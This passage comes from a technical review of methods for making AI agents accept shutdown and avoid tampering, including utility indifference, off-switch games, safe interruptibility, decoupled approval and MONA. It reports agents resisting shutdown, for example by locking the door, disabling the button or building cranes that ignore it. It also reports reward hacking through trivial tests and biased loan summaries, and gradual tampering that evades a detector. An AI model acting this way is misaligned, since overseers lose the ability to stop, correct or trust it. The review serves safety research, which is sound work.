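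The costs and the gain count only if the button is not pressed. The coin and the arm come from Soares and colleagues, and the other two actions test different weaknesses.

### Four sets of scores

A plain maximiser weights each outcome by its real probability. If the agent watches, the work goes ahead half the time and is then worth 5 on average, so the expected value is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If it locks the door, the work always goes ahead, and the expected value is 5 − 1 = 4. With the arm, the work goes ahead only if the coin lands heads and the human doesn't press, so the expected value is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. Neglect has an expected value of 0.5 × 5.1 − 0.5 × 100 = −47.45. The agent locks the door because that option has the highest expected value.

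If the button is pressed, compensation, as in utility indifference, gives the agent the value it would have expected without a press. Each action is therefore worth its average over the cases with no press, which is 5 for watching and 4 for locking the door. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the average is 10 − 1 = 9. Neglect is worth 5.1, because the correction after a press is 5.1 + 100 = 105.1, which cancels the harm. The agent therefore builds the arm. It is then stopped three times in four, and the actual value of its work is 2.25.

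Without the arm, this agent would choose neglect. Soares and colleagues prove more generally (Theorem 6) that a compensated agent accepts any gain in its normal work, however small, even if doing so makes a later shutdown enormously worse.

Intervening sets the button to "not pressed" and leaves the coin alone. Watching is again worth 5 and locking the door 4. The arm no longer removes tails from the average, so it is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Neglect is worth 5.1 because the button is never pressed in the imagined world. This is the highest value, so the agent neglects the mechanism, although doing so is actually worth −47.45.

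A path-specific objective with Watch as its default evaluates each action using the button press that would have happened if the agent had only watched. In half the cases the button counts as pressed, whatever the agent does and whatever the coin shows. The agent watches, because watching has the highest value, 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Locking the door can't undo those presses, so it is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. The arm is also worth 2. Neglect is worth 0.5 × 5.1 − 0.5 × 100 = −47.45.

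| Method | Watch | Lock | Arm | Neglect | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximiser | 2.5 | 4 | 2.25 | −47.45 | Lock |
| Compensation | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5.1 | Arm |
| Intervention to "not pressed" | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5.1 | Neglect |
| Path-specific, Watch as default | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | −47.45 | Watch |

The two newer shutdown methods fail here too. Thornley's neutral agent compares actions separately for an early stop and a full day. Building the arm is worth the same as watching if the agent is stopped early, and 9 instead of 5 if it runs a full day, so the agent builds it. Under Hudson's transformation, the agent scores each action as if it will refuse to stop. This gives the same figures as the intervention, so the agent neglects the mechanism and then accepts the stop that does the damage.

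### How much depends on the baseline

The path-specific agent watches only because a press is likely under the default. If p is the probability of that press, watching is worth 5(1 − p) and neglect is worth 5.1(1 − p) − 100p. Neglect is worth more when 0.1(1 − p) > 100p, which holds when p is below about 0.1%.

Designers could end up there in several ways. A fixed baseline holds the button at its current setting, "not pressed", so p is 0 and the scores match those of the intervention. Locking the door as the default has the same effect. Or the human may actually press the button only once in 2,000 days. Neglect then scores higher, 5.05 against 5.00, and is a mistake only if −100 understates the harm. How well the agent looks after its stopping mechanism therefore depends on the designers' estimates of p and of the harm.

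This problem illustrates the methods but doesn't rank them in general. If locking the door carried a penalty of 3, for example, the plain maximiser would watch too.

It also leaves out a weakness of interventions. Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) considers an AI that cares only about rare cases in which a hidden mechanism blocks the button or presses it automatically. In the blocked cases, people may press the button without effect and then try something stronger, such as bombs, so the AI has a reason to manipulate them so that they don't.

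The same thing can happen here. Suppose the human cuts the power when pressing the button has no effect, which makes the day's work worthless. With the button set to "not pressed", the human still tries to press it half the time, so watching is worth only 2.5. If the agent could give up 1 to talk the human out of cutting the power, it would do so, because it would then expect 4. The path-specific agent has no reason to do this in this problem, because its recorded presses occur in exactly the cases where the human would have tried to press.

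### What counts as a good choice

The path-specific agent's choice to watch looks safe and sensible by its own numbers, but those numbers may be wrong, which is why people want a stop button. Carey and Everitt therefore judge an agent by the utility of the human it serves, with 0 as the neutral level. Their main example is a chatbot that earns reward for keeping a user talking. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window when they do. Carey and Everitt define three requirements.

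*Obedience* means that a request to shut down would certainly lead to a shutdown:

P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1,

where H=0 is the request and S=0 means that the agent, and any other agent it has built, has shut down. Because the formula uses an intervention, it also covers requests that the human would never actually make.

A human is *vigilant* if they request a shutdown whenever, given the information they have, letting the agent continue is worse than stopping it. A vigilant human may also request unnecessary shutdowns. The agent must ensure that the human is vigilant.

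*Caution* means that if the agent were shut down, the human's expected utility would be at least 0. Without this requirement, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would have no reason to stop it.

An agent that meets all three requirements is *shutdown instructable*, and Carey and Everitt prove that its human's expected utility is never negative. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the agent to stop, and it does. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution ensures that always stopping is worth at least 0. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, in general, an agent can be responsive to human control without being of net benefit, and vice versa. Carey and Everitt can guarantee non-negative utility because vigilance and caution already refer to what is good for the human.

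Suppose the human in the worked problem values the outcomes as the agent does. Locking the door violates the obedience requirement, because a request no longer stops the agent. Neglect violates the caution requirement, because a stop reduces the outcome's value by 100. Watching and building the arm both meet all three requirements, since the arm only stops the agent more often than necessary. Soares and colleagues would still reject the arm, because they don't want the agent to have any incentive to cause a button press.

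Carey and Everitt accept that their definition permits some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall effect was good. In return, testers can use an agent's behaviour to check whether it meets the definition, without knowing its goals.

Carey and Everitt also consider agents that shut down whenever they should, whether or not anybody asks. Such an agent could manipulate its user into giving the wrong instruction, then work out what the user really wanted and do the opposite of what they said. This works unless the user simply wants the agent to obey, in which case the user's expected utility in the chatbot example is −1, compared with 0 for shutting the chatbot down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent leaves people at least as well off as an immediate shutdown, across all changes of mind that preserve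 their vigilance, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

### When compensation is enough

An agent is *weakly* shutdown instructable if it is cautious, ensures vigilance and obeys every request the human actually makes. In circumstances where the human never makes a request, it might have ignored one. Utility indifference secures this form of control under Carey and Everitt's four conditions (Proposition 16), given a large enough penalty for failing to shut down. In brief, the conditions are that the agent's first action must leave the human vigilant and the agent able to obey, each instruction must stay possible, and a shutdown must never leave the human with negative expected utility.

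The last two conditions apply even to policies the agent would never choose. The worked problem violates both, because the agent could lock the door, which would prevent a request, or neglect the mechanism, which would make a shutdown harmful. If the designers removed both options, all four conditions would hold, again assuming the human shares the agent's values. The compensated agent would still build the arm, since weak instructability doesn't rule it out.

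Carey and Everitt also examine *causal indifference*, Taylor's proposal to intervene on the request in both directions. It adds the value of normal work when the request is set to "continue" to the value of shutting down when it is set to "stop". In the worked problem, the agent watches if the value of shutting down includes the harm, because the "stop" half of the score then penalises neglect. By Proposition 17, causal indifference guarantees the full form of instructability if at least one obedient policy exists and the agent's best policies are cautious and ensure vigilance. It does not require that every instruction remain possible.

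Neither form of indifference gives the agent a reason to keep the human vigilant. A causally indifferent agent will manipulate its user for extra reward, just as a utility-indifferent one will.

Carey and Everitt therefore propose turning the requirements into constraints, so that the agent maximises reward only over policies that are obedient, cautious and certain to keep the human vigilant. In the worked problem, this rules out locking the door and neglect. The agent then chooses watching, which scores 2.5, rather than the arm, which scores 2.25, without compensation or an imagined world. But vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility, and designers who knew that utility could have the agent maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan so that the human stays informed, or penalising large and irreversible effects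 to encourage caution.

### Deferring because the human may know better

All the indifference methods take the agent's goal as given. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead studies a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot has a plan worth U to the human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

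A rational human allows the plan only if U is at least 0. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative (Theorem 1). The robot has a reason to keep its off switch because the human pressing it would be evidence that the plan is bad.

The human in the worked problem presses at random, so a press is evidence of nothing. An uncertain agent would lock the door, just as the plain maximiser does. But suppose the coin decides whether the human will find the work worth 10 or −10, and the human knows which and presses if it is −10. The agent knows only that the two are equally likely. Its scores are:

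- Watch: 0.5 × 10 = 5
- Lock: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 − 1 = −1
- Arm: 0.5 × 9 = 4.5
- Neglect: 0.5 × 10.1 − 0.5 × 100 = −44.95

The agent watches, and it has a positive reason to keep the stopping mechanism in good order, which an indifferent agent may lack.

That reason weakens as the agent becomes more confident or the human less reliable. Suppose locking the door carries no penalty, the agent is 90% sure that the work is worth 10, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Locking the door is worth 9 − 1 = 8 and watching is worth 9(1 − e) − e = 9 − 10e, so the agent locks the door if the human errs more than 10% of the time. If the agent is 99% sure, it locks the door if the human errs more than 1% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent defers only to a human who errs less often than it expects its own best guess to be wrong, so an agent certain of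 the human's goal defers only to someone who never errs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, π′ is its slope, and an override is any human decision against the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the plan's value. The second is what overrides would cost if they were as random as lightning. The researchers don't treat deference as always desirable. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for instance, shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

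Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because in simulations too much uncertainty made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Nalisnick adds in *The Off-Switch Problem* that it may be hard to guarantee that the robot carries out the plan it proposed.

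Private information weakens the result even with a perfectly rational human. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the human and the AI each know things the other doesn't, and find that the best joint strategy sometimes has the AI avoid shutdown. Letting the two exchange limited information never lowers their expected payoff, but it can make the AI defer less.

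A more basic difficulty is getting an agent to pursue the human's utility at all. Hudson calls this an open problem and notes that the corrigibility transformation works without solving it. Soares and colleagues give the example of a system that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would be eager to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, yet it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It doesn't consider that the programmers may have made a mistake in specifying its goal, so it treats their objections as irrelevant. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise describes how an agent has a reason to avoid being overridden if it treats its goal as settled and human intervention as outside interference with no corrective value.

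*The Oversight Game* (2025) removes the requirement that the AI be uncertain. The AI chooses between acting alone and asking for oversight, a setup that includes the off-switch game as a special case. It defers because it has learned that asking leads to higher reward when the risks are high, so the designers must reward asking correctly.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it needs to know | What it removes | Typical failure |
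|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | The agent's expected value with and without a press, after each action | Any reason to sacrifice work to change the chance of a press | The agent arranges a press after bad luck, or neglects the stopping mechanism |
| Effective disbelief | An event whose probability the agent can't change | Any reason to plan for that event | The agent accepts bad bets on the event |
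| Intervention to one value | A causal model and the value to set | Any gain from influencing the variable | The agent doesn't prepare for other values |
| Causal indifference | A causal model and a weight for each value | Any gain from influencing the variable, while leaving a reason to prepare | The agent makes bad bets or blocks people's backup measures |
| Path-specific objective | A default action, and what the variable would have been under it | The control incentive on the variable | A poor baseline, or harmful side effects on an unstable variable |
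| Neutrality | The quality of the results for each possible time of shutdown | Any reason to pay for a later or earlier shutdown | The agent manages the news, or training instils neutrality only in part |
| Corrigibility transformation | The predicted reward of each action if the agent refuses to stop | Any reason to resist correction through the designated channel | The agent plans as if it will not have to stop |
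| Uncertainty about the human's goal | A sound way to learn the goal, and how often the human errs | Any reason to override a well-informed human | The agent overrides people once it is confident enough |
| Constraints on obedience, vigilance and caution | The human's true utility, what the human knows and what counts as a shutdown | All policies that break the constraints | Designers can't state the constraints exactly |

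## Training an agent so that the indifference is learned

The methods so far assume an agent that maximises a written objective. Developers of most current systems instead let the system act, score the results, and adjust it towards behaviour that scored well. What the system learns depends on the learning algorithm and the training data as well as the reward. If operators stop the system during training, they change those data, and the system may learn to avoid being stopped.

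### How an interruption becomes a lesson

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a human has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting one, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors. The designers chose the right reward for the task, but their interventions biased what the robot learned.

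Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to fix this by deleting the interrupted episodes from the data probably introduces a bias too. The agent then averages only over episodes without an interruption, which can again leave out bad outcomes.

Their solution first treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When somebody presses the button, the agent follows an "interruption policy", such as standing still, and the learning algorithm records those actions as if the agent had chosen them. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as it should if nobody were going to interrupt it again.

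Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), for the long-run reward of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate for that step towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest estimate for any action in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the estimate for the action the agent actually takes in the next state)

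Here r is the immediate reward and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on later rewards.

Take a two-state example, based on one by Orseau and Armstrong, with γ = 0.5. In the warehouse, a robot can stay for a reward of 0.9 or go out to the yard for a reward of 1. In the yard, it can work for a reward of 1 or stand still for nothing, and either way it returns to the warehouse. Going out and working every time is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying in the warehouse forever is worth 1.8. Operators now interrupt half the robot's visits to the yard by making it stand still. The estimates settle at these values:

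| Action | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the yard | 2 | 1.9 |
| Stand still in the yard | 1 | 0.9 |
| Go out to the yard | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × (1.9 + 0.9)/2 = 1.7 |
| Stay in the warehouse | 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 | 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.8 |

Q-learning correctly learns from the interruptions that standing still earns little. Its estimate for going out to the yard assumes that the robot will take the best action there, so the interruptions don't lower it. Sarsa's estimate averages in the forced actions, which lowers it, so a robot trained with Sarsa learns to stay in the warehouse, where nobody interrupts it.

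Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by changing only its target, which uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy even when an interruption forces a different one. Armstrong and O'Rourke get the same result with a corrective reward that compensates for the difference in value between the action the agent would have taken and the one it was made to take. In the yard example, this reward is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. For Q-learning, the corrective reward is always zero because the target doesn't depend on what the agent does next.

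These results hold only in the limit, after the agent has tried every action in every state many times. If operators stopped the robot on every visit to the yard, it could never learn what reward working there earns. The proofs therefore assume that the button fails at random, less and less often. Under one schedule Orseau and Armstrong allow, the button may fail 10% of the time after 100 visits to a state and 1% after 10,000. They also point out that a safely interruptible agent won't prepare for scheduled interruptions, such as a nightly 2 a.m. shutdown, although its operators would want it to.

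### Which algorithms ignore the button

Q-learning avoids the bias only if the data record the action that the robot actually performed. If designers treat a button press as something the world did to the agent, they record the action it intended instead. Working in the yard then seems to earn 1 half the time and nothing the other half, so the bias returns and Q-learning values going out at 1.7 and staying at 1.8, just as Sarsa did.

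*Enter the Matrix* (2017) shows what such a bias can cause. A simulated agent that was interrupted during training learned by trial and error to leave its post, disable the interruption button and return. Its total reward was 9,945, slightly below the theoretical maximum, because the detour took time.

Whether an agent learns to ignore interruptions depends on the equation that its algorithm solves in the limit. Earlier researchers had suspected that it depended on whether the algorithm is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about the best policy while following another. Q-learning is off-policy, and Sarsa is "on-policy". *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the corrected form of Sarsa ignores interruptions too, although it is still on-policy.

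They tested this with a task that an agent could do in a simulation or in reality. Doing the task honestly earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 more in either. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3.

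| Algorithm | What it learned to do | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and corrected Sarsa | Choose reality and exploit the flaw everywhere | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Choose the simulation and exploit the flaw there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies, which search for the policy with the highest total reward | Choose reality, behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality | 3 |

Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt prefer the agents with the lowest reward, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward function.

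The same blindness can hurt the agent. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves would be random. The algorithms that left their off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions treats drunkenness and an operator's override the same way. Designers can get both cases right only by treating the override as a change to the agent's action and the drunkenness as part of the world.

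Language-model agents usually learn through policy gradients, which make actions more likely when high reward follows. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible, so the result for Q-learning gives developers of these agents little assurance.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Interruptions can cause training to reward an agent for influencing a protected variable, and so can feedback that the agent is able to corrupt. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers an assistant trained on its user's satisfaction, which might learn to make the user easier to satisfy.

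In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to score the other, called the query. The score reflects all the expected consequences of the query, so the agent doesn't need to add up later rewards. Training then changes only the probability of the query.

Suppose an agent can either work or tamper. The supervisor scores working at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. The agent currently does each half the time. Ordinary training gives it 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time regardless of which action the supervisor is asked to score, so tampering adds an average of 5 to either score. Working then averages 1 + 5 = 6 and tampering 0 + 5 = 5, so the agent learns to work.

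Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds in general for policy gradients if tampering adds the same amount to the score for every query. Tampering then leaves the expected update unchanged. They admit that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the score only for queries about themselves. If tampering were self-aggrandizing in the example, and the agent tampered with probability p, queries about tampering would receive 10p on average. Training would discourage tampering if p was below 0.1 and encourage it if p was above 0.1.

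The researchers tested the method in a 3D game where an agent collects apples. The game stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
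| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the executed action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Secure reward that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain by tampering, so its 6% rate roughly shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks by accident. Looking only one step ahead accounts for much of the improvement. Agents trained on approval of their own actions tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to apples, but didn't go looking for the blocks.

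The penalty failed even though the detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent. The new agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval did better, and it used no information about what counts as tampering.

This approach requires more of the supervisor, who has to judge actions that nobody carried out. In these experiments, the approval came from a network that had already learned the game from its true rewards. The agents needed about 100 million steps of training, and in most real tasks people would have to give the approval.

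### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, also relies on approval but drops the separate query. The agent's reward for each step is

r^I + r^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. Training optimises each step for this sum alone and never passes later rewards back to earlier steps. An agent can therefore learn a long plan only if the overseer sees the point of each step in advance.

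The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps. Theorem 3.1 in *MONA* applies the path test for control incentives. In ordinary training, the action at step i affects the current state and, through it, every later state and reward, so the agent has a control incentive on all of these states and rewards. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the objective for step i, so no path leads through a later state to anything the agent is optimising. The agent has a control incentive only on the current state, reward and approval.

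MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the step it is taking. Developers have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested MONA in three settings, giving the MONA agent and the ordinary agent the same rewards in the first two. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic judge checked that the tests were correct, but not how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned a lower measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

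In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only the summary. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored more. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, than for Welsh ones. A monitor that read its summaries found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers switched the nationality and nothing else, only the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply.

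The third setting was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with the other box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original project's released data. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

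### Where the overseer's forecast comes from

These results depend on approval that does not use the actual outcome. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model, and nationality again affected the decisions. Training still optimized only one step ahead, but the approval now rewarded writing these summaries, which was the first half of the hack.

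The grid agent had a nearly ideal overseer, which calculated approval from a policy that already solved the task properly. Heath replaced this overseer with two simple classifiers. One predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, the other predicted whether it would lead to hacking, and the approval was the difference between their predictions. The best agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

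That is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, since, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original project, and mostly ran each configuration once. Longer training might make the agents competent or bring the hacking back.

Even with good approval, MONA can reduce performance. An agent trained with it does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly values each step assuming the expert will take over afterwards. But the agent is unlikely to find a good plan that its overseer can't appreciate. The researchers' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have given it low approval.

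Because of this drawback, the Google DeepMind researchers advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA. They thought the risks from those systems were small enough for developers to rely on monitoring and fixing problems as they appeared. They made an exception for safety properties where even a low rate of disguised failure would be unacceptable. For those properties, they compared training an agent against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behavior that survives is whatever the monitor can't detect.

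### The objective and the learned goal

When a diagram shows no control incentive, that result applies to the best policy for the training objective. A trained network may have learned a different policy that scored equally well in training. Suppose an agent learns never to touch its shutdown button, and in every training environment the button is behind a red door. It may have learned that touching the button gains it nothing, or it may have learned to avoid red doors. Agents that learned these two lessons would behave the same in training but could behave differently if the button were behind a green door.

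*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a real case of this kind, in which language models were trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was accurate for every training question, but the models learned to aim for position A instead of the correct answer, and their behaviour also shifted on data outside the training set.

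The learning algorithm can also undermine indifference. Q-learning with decoupled approval needs a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. Uesato and colleagues found that without this correction, the algorithm can converge on tampering even though the feedback is the same. In the apple game, omitting it raised tampering from 12% to 19%. An auditor who looked only at the reward would have missed the difference. The recommenders that context swapping was meant to fix had a similar problem, because their incentive came from the process that selected which learners to copy.

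Earlier training also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then put each agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one it went to. A single score for each object predicted which of the two the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

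Many agents still valued features of their first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the new features. For example, an agent trained to find red crosses and then black crosses would tend to value crosses more and learn little about black. Reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

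This is a warning for developers who add an indifference method as the last stage of training. If earlier training taught a model to value influence over its users, a new objective that doesn't reward that influence may leave the old value in place. The agents were small networks in simple mazes, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown. More hopefully, Brown and Young could predict much of the agents' behaviour from their training history, using a model with a few variables.

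Some evidence suggests that changing an agent's incentives can undo a habit it has learned. The MONA researchers took a grid agent that always blocked the camera and continued its training with MONA. It stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained agent. But it trained in the same environment where the researchers tested it, so it could discover that blocking was no longer rewarded. The test of DReST, the training scheme for neutrality about shutdown, was harder. It used questions about probabilities that the training had never covered, and the training's effect carried over only in part.

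The MONA researchers accept that their method removes a reason for hacking but doesn't rule it out. An agent might still set up a long-term hack because the first step happens to earn a high reward. Other parts of a model's training might also give it a character that leads it to pursue hacks its reward doesn't encourage.

### Erasing a concept inside the network

Developers can also try to blind a trained network directly. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. *Concept erasure* alters the activations so that later layers can't extract a chosen concept, such as an applicant's nationality, from them. This resembles deleting an information link in a causal influence diagram, except that the link is inside the agent.

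The usual test is a linear probe, a simple model that tries to predict the concept from a weighted sum of the activations. If the probe succeeds, developers can remove the direction it relies on and test again. But passing this test doesn't mean that the information is gone. Suppose three of the activations carry nationality:

- The first is 1 for Welsh applicants and −1 for English ones.
- The second and third are each 1 or −1, equally often for both groups. They have the same sign if the applicant is Welsh and opposite signs if the applicant is English.

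Setting the first activation to zero removes everything that a standard linear probe can use, because the other two have the same average for both groups. But a later layer can still recover nationality perfectly by multiplying the second activation by the third. Erasure is therefore complete only against a particular class of functions, and the later layers of a network can usually compute more than a linear probe can.

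Further training can restore the concept if using it still raises the reward. If developers erased it by editing the network's weights once, training can change the weights back. If they remove the concept's direction every time the network runs, training can encode the concept in another form or rebuild it in a later layer from clues such as a person's address. The loan experiment shows how strong the pressure to recover a concept can be, although it hid nationality in the text rather than in the activations. Developers who plan to keep training a model should therefore remove the reward for using a concept as well as the concept itself.

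Erasure is also unsuitable for some protected variables. A model that can't represent its shutdown button can't respond to it. Erasing a recommender's representation of users' tastes, like hiding their click history from it, would not remove its incentive to change those tastes.

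## Whether the indifference survives self-modification and new agents

An agent might edit its own code to remove its indifference, or write software for new machines that lack it. In a 2010 report, Armstrong considers an AI that redesigns itself and adopts a new utility function whenever it judges that this will better serve the old one. Armstrong treats compensation as a filter F, which turns an ordinary utility function u into a compensated one, v = F(u). Applying the filter again changes nothing, because the averages it equalises are already equal, so F(v) = v. Any function that the filter leaves unchanged is indifferent to the event. Armstrong expects an AI with such a function to replace it only with another of the same kind.

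The factory agent shows why this is plausible. With compensation, it values leaving its shutdown button alone at 100 clips. If it rewrote itself without the compensation, its new self would jam the button and make 95 clips. The agent judges this outcome by its present goal, so it keeps the compensation because removing it would lose 5 clips.

Armstrong considers this an open question. Another agent might vow to blow up any AI with a compensated utility function, which would give that AI a good reason to remove the filter. The AI might also keep the filter but defeat its purpose, for example by valuing rebellion more in worlds where the compensated event never comes up. Armstrong suggests coding the filter in one central place where people can easily verify it, and warns that keeping a self-improving AI indifferent takes great care.

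### Machines that ignore the button

Keeping the compensation does not ensure that the shutdown button keeps working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is about to start a construction project and must write the software for the heavy machinery. It can include code that safely halts the machines when somebody presses the button, or leave it out.

Suppose the finished building is worth 1,000, but the delay from the extra programming reduces this to 999. After a press, the shutdown utility U_S is 1 if everything stops safely and −1,000,000 if the cranes keep moving. The correction term makes up the difference from the value without a press.

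| Software | Value without a press | U_S after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines stop safely | 999 | 1 | 998 | 999 |
| Machines ignore the button | 1,000 | −1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The agent leaves the safety feature out. By Theorem 6, it does so for even the smallest gain in its normal work, no matter how much harm would follow a press. The correction has to cancel whatever the agent expects from U_S, so raising the penalty for a bad shutdown, even to a billion, would raise the correction by the same amount.

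Soares and colleagues think this problem is harder to fix than managing the news, because it comes from the balancing that makes the agent indifferent. They also see a conflict between two of their own requirements. Until somebody presses the button, the agent should pursue its normal goal exactly as an ordinary maximiser would, but it should also preserve its ability to shut down, which an ordinary maximiser would not use resources to do. Designers therefore have to decide how much of its resources the agent should devote to preserving that ability. "At all costs" is a bad answer, since the agent might use up resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Designers must also define shutdown for an agent that operates machines. Cutting off control of a crane at once could endanger people nearby, while an orderly dismantling might require parts of the agent to run for days.

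Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, though they don't explain how. The 2010 construction does not seem to avoid it. Its agent plans as if the shutdown signal never gets through, so it loses nothing by building cranes that would ignore the signal.

Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown includes any subagents the agent has built. An agent in their model can therefore decide to obey and still fail to shut down, if something it built earlier is still running. Their guarantee for utility indifference excludes this case by assuming that the agent can still obey after any first action it might favour.

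Causal indifference requires only that some obedient policy exists, and Carey and Everitt conclude that a causally indifferent agent refrains from building subagents that won't stop. The agent's score adds the value of normal work to the value of shutdown, so in the construction example safe software scores 999 + 1 = 1,000, and the other software scores 1,000 − 1,000,000 = −999,000. No correction cancels the harm, so the agent writes the safe software. But this works only if the shutdown utility takes the cranes into account. If it were 1 whenever the main computer switched off, the safe software would score 1,000 and the other 1,001, so the agent would leave out the safety feature.

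### A payment that the agent can do without

The corrective reward that Armstrong and O'Rourke give an agent when its goal changes does not give it a reason to preserve the arrangement. Suppose that, at the moment of change, the agent could still get 100 from its old reward R and expects to get 80 from the new one, R'. It then receives a correction of 20, for a total of 100. If it deleted the whole arrangement in advance and went on maximising R, it would also get 100. Even the smallest side benefit of deletion, such as a little freed memory, would therefore lead the agent to delete the arrangement.

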